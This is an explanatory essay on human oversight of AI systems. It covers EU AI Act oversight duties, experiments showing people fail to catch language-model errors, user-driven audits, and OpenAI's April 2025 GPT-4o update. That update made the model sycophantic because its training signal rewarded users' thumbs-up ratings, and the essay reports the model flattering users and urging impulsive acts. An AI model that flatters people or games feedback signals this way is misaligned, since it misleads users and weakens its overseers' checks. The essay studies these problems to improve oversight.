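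| Judge that it matters | The programmer realizes that the passwords may have reached another company | No, but it needs knowledge of the subject |
| Report or intervene | The programmer stops the agent or tells its developer | Only to prevent the harm in advance |
| Have someone act | The developer blocks the agent from such files | No |

To keep an AI agent from opening a file of passwords, a programmer must foresee that it might. If the programmer finds out from the log an hour later, they can still change the passwords. But when nobody can undo the harm, as with a payment to a fraudster, recognizing the mistake afterward helps only the next user.

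Noticing a problem sometimes depends on prediction too. Anyone who can spell will recognize a misspelled word, whatever they expected from the writing assistant. But a Facebook feed looks normal when a friend's post has been left out, so only someone who expected the post can notice that it's missing.

Overseers can't check everything a heavily used AI produces, so they also have to predict which outputs are most likely to be wrong and concentrate on those. Someone who expects a chatbot to struggle with the same questions people do will check its answers to the hardest questions and may miss a mistake on an easy one.

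### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act sets rules for oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, the provider, usually the system's developer, must make it possible for the people assigned to oversee it to

- understand what it can and can't do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
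- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The first of these duties comes closest to requiring prediction. Deciding when to press a stop button may also require it, but pressing the button does not. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, the law also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This check relies on recognition alone, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

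Deployers' duties mostly concern the later steps. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately.

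As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on August 2, 2026, but an amending law moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by other EU safety rules, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the date as August 2, 2028.

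The amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, exempts systems already in use before these dates unless their design later changes significantly. Even without such changes, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The law also requires companies to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

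Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify what share of a system's errors an overseer should be able to catch. For automation bias, it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it, and people can be aware of a bias and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers.

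### Can people do what the rules assume?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, is the best-known critique of such rules. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from earlier research that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. Green argues that the policies are worse than useless because they create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, and because they shift the blame for failures onto the people operating them.

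A more recent experiment shows how hard it can be to check a language model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, for as long as they liked. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got three of each person's four right. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

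| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People after questioning the model | 71% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Participants did better with the model's help, but no better than the model alone. Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) still answered it correctly. In 20 of those conversations, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work on a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

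These figures imply that participants also ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions that the model had right. Whether an overseer with the power to overrule an AI makes decisions more accurate depends on both kinds of change:

change in accuracy = (AI's error rate × share of errors corrected) − (AI's success rate × share of right answers spoiled)

Here, that is 0.25 × 0.38 − 0.75 × 0.18, or about −0.04, which matches the four-point gap in the table. A net benefit becomes harder to achieve as AI improves. If an AI is right 99% of the time and an overseer corrects half of its errors, the overseer can spoil only about one right answer in 200 before doing more harm than good. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so it is too strict where a missed error could kill someone and a needless correction does little harm. It also doesn't apply to an overseer who only asks for a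 second opinion, because a false alarm then wastes time but doesn't change the decision.

### Twenty minutes of research

The participants in this experiment had only a few minutes per question and no outside sources, so Recchia and colleagues ran a second experiment with 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task. They gave each freelancer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave their own estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 (right 75% of the time), and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to investigate.

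Neither group was more accurate than the model, with people who had the list right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. On average, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This happened even among participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirms three true statements in an argument may come to trust its conclusion, even though the mistake is in the fourth.

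The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Web searches may also turn up misleading evidence on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case people who had never seen its answers would have made mistakes on them too. Ten other people researched the questions without any AI answer, and their average accuracy was also 73%. Seeing the answer therefore doesn't seem to have made people much less accurate overall, though ten people are too few to be sure, and their scores varied widely. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

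Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier, more encouraging study, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model did worse. The researchers suspect participants succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only when people know things the model doesn't, and newer models have fewer such gaps in general knowledge.

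### The case for keeping people involved

Supporters of oversight rules can reply that human overseers aren't meant to be the only safeguard. Under Article 14, their purpose is to reduce risks, particularly those that remain once the law's other requirements, such as good training data and accurate documentation, are met. An overseer who catches a third of the remaining errors may then be worth having, if they don't reverse too many correct decisions. Green notes that the European Commission considered human oversight "strictly necessary".

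People also sometimes have information about a case that the software lacks. Green cites Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child abuse and neglect. When it produced wrong scores, staff overrode many of them. This is a better model for oversight than the Lojban questions, because the staff knew their subject and had other information about the families.

Green's criticism is strongest when the presence of an overseer becomes the reason for allowing a risky system. Green proposes that agencies first show evidence that their planned oversight works, then give the public a chance to review it. Places like Allegheny County, where the evidence is good, could still use human overseers. But Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that policymakers in the United States still often treat a human reviewer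 as the default safeguard.

### The flattering chatbot of April 2025

One of the clearest examples of informal oversight involves OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

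Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its other tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' vague unease and the users' approval, and it released the update.

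Users' approval had also helped cause the problem. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B test also counted thumbs-ups, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at earning them.

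| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model isn't behaving as it should, and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

Meanwhile, users had complained that the chatbot had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, so it is unclear how much the public complaints contributed to its decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

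The testers managed the first two steps of oversight: they knew how the model normally behaved and sensed a change. But they didn't establish what the change was or why it mattered, and OpenAI didn't act on their concerns. The public complaints were more specific, and OpenAI could not easily ignore the people making them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even if only one in 100,000 had complained, that would have been 5,000 people.

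It is less obvious why the users in the A/B test had liked the same model. They may have been reacting to individual replies. People may enjoy a compliment at first but become suspicious after several more, and OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People on social media could also compare their conversations and see that the chatbot was praising everyone.

The withdrawal was fast partly because this failure was easy to catch. It was widespread, appeared in ordinary conversations, and required no special knowledge to recognize. OpenAI could also return to the previous version. The company's later problem with "calculator hacking" was much harder for users to spot.

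### What users can find together

Users had exposed problems in this way before. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), by Shen and colleagues, examines 15 cases in which ordinary people investigated harmful behavior in systems they used. In one, Twitter users noticed that the site's software for cropping photo previews seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. Twitter had tested the software for bias before releasing it and missed the problem.

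Users could investigate the software without understanding how it worked. A user could post a picture with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other and see which one appeared in the preview. Others could repeat the test with different pictures, which helped show whether the first result was a coincidence. Shen and colleagues describe a typical process in which someone notices a problem, others hear about it, people test possible explanations together, and, ideally, the company fixes it.

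A large group also includes people who know things a team of testers may not. In another of the paper's examples, a captioning system labeled mosques and synagogues as churches, a mistake that someone who worships at a mosque would recognize immediately. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, argue that expert audits test only the hypotheses experts think of, while users see effects of algorithms that the experts don't. They propose software to help users turn a suspicion into a hypothesis, collect evidence and report the results.

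These successes can't show how often users catch problems, because the known cases exclude any that nobody noticed. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues observe in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* that researchers don't understand well how users are often so effective. It probably helps when outputs are public and easy to compare. Anyone could look at cropped photos on Twitter, but someone denied a bank loan usually can't see how the bank treated similar applicants. Companies may also find it easier to ignore a problem that affects a small group with little influence online.

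### What deployers can see

A deployer can make comparisons that its customers and individual employees can't. Suppose a company's hiring software rejects 30% of applicants who have taken a career break and 20% of equally qualified applicants who haven't. A recruiter who handles ten of each would see, on average, three rejections in the first group and two in the second. But there is about a 40% chance that this recruiter will see no difference, or a difference in the opposite direction. In the company's records of 1,000 of each, the averages would be 300 and 200, and the first group would almost always have more rejections.

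| What a deployer has | What it can reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Patterns across thousands of cases, and sudden changes after an update | Problems that depend on facts the logs don't record |
| Knowledge of the field | Outputs that look reasonable but are wrong or harmful | Mistakes that the deployer's own experts would make |
| Data on outcomes | Whether accepted applicants turned out to be good employees | Whether rejected applicants would have been |

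The gap in the last row is hard to close because a company never finds out how well someone it didn't hire would have worked. It could learn more by hiring a few people the software rejected, or by having recruiters assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the software's decision.

Deployers lack much of what the developer knows. They usually can't examine the training data or the model's internal activity, and they may not learn of failures at other companies that use the same system. The developer could find a rare error by combining reports from many deployers, but only if deployers send them.

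Some deployers may not have assigned anyone to monitor the AI's behavior. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, says that teams asked to document their human oversight point to an organizational chart and assume it is enough. A chart may show who is responsible, but not whether that person has the training to recognize a problem or the authority to switch the system off.

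### Measures for each step

Developers and deployers can make each step easier, although researchers have tested some of these measures much more thoroughly than others.

| Measure | Step it helps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users about updates and known limits | Expect normal behavior | Players in Bansal's game lost money when an update moved the errors |
| Giving feedback on outcomes | Expect normal behavior | Feedback improved people's predictions in the Vicki experiment |
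| Showing arguments for both answers | Judge that it matters | People in Recchia's first experiment corrected more of the model's errors |
| Providing a channel for detailed reports | Report or intervene | Users found the bias in Twitter's photo cropping |
| Giving someone the authority to stop a release or suspend a system | Have someone act | OpenAI overrode its testers' concerns about GPT-4o |
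| Having specialists test for rare behavior | Notice a departure | OpenAI's audit covered far more ChatGPT replies than any one user sees |

Update notices should list the tasks the new version does worse, because users can't tell from a higher average score where to be careful. OpenAI didn't actively announce its April 2025 update, which it expected to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small changes and explain their known limitations. For rare problems, users may also need the repeated reminders that Beggiato recommends.

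Feedback needs to include failures, because a run of successes made Jones's participants easier to mislead. A deployer that knows how past cases turned out could have new staff practice on a selection of them that includes the system's typical mistakes.

The evidence for showing people both sides of an argument is promising but limited. In Recchia's first experiment, participants who read the model's arguments for each answer before questioning it were more accurate when the model was wrong than those who didn't see the arguments. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% compared with 69%).

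A reporting channel should let people describe what seems wrong even if they can't explain it. A thumbs-down can't convey that a chatbot has become too agreeable, and a user who enjoys the flattery won't press it. Developers can group similar reports to look for a pattern, but someone must have the power to act on any pattern they find. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when the evidence is hard to quantify and the A/B tests look good.

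Specialist testing is most valuable for behavior that ordinary users are unlikely to encounter or recognize. Specialists can run thousands of conversations and vary the context deliberately, but they still have to decide what to look for, and users' complaints can help with that. OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process after it withdrew the update.
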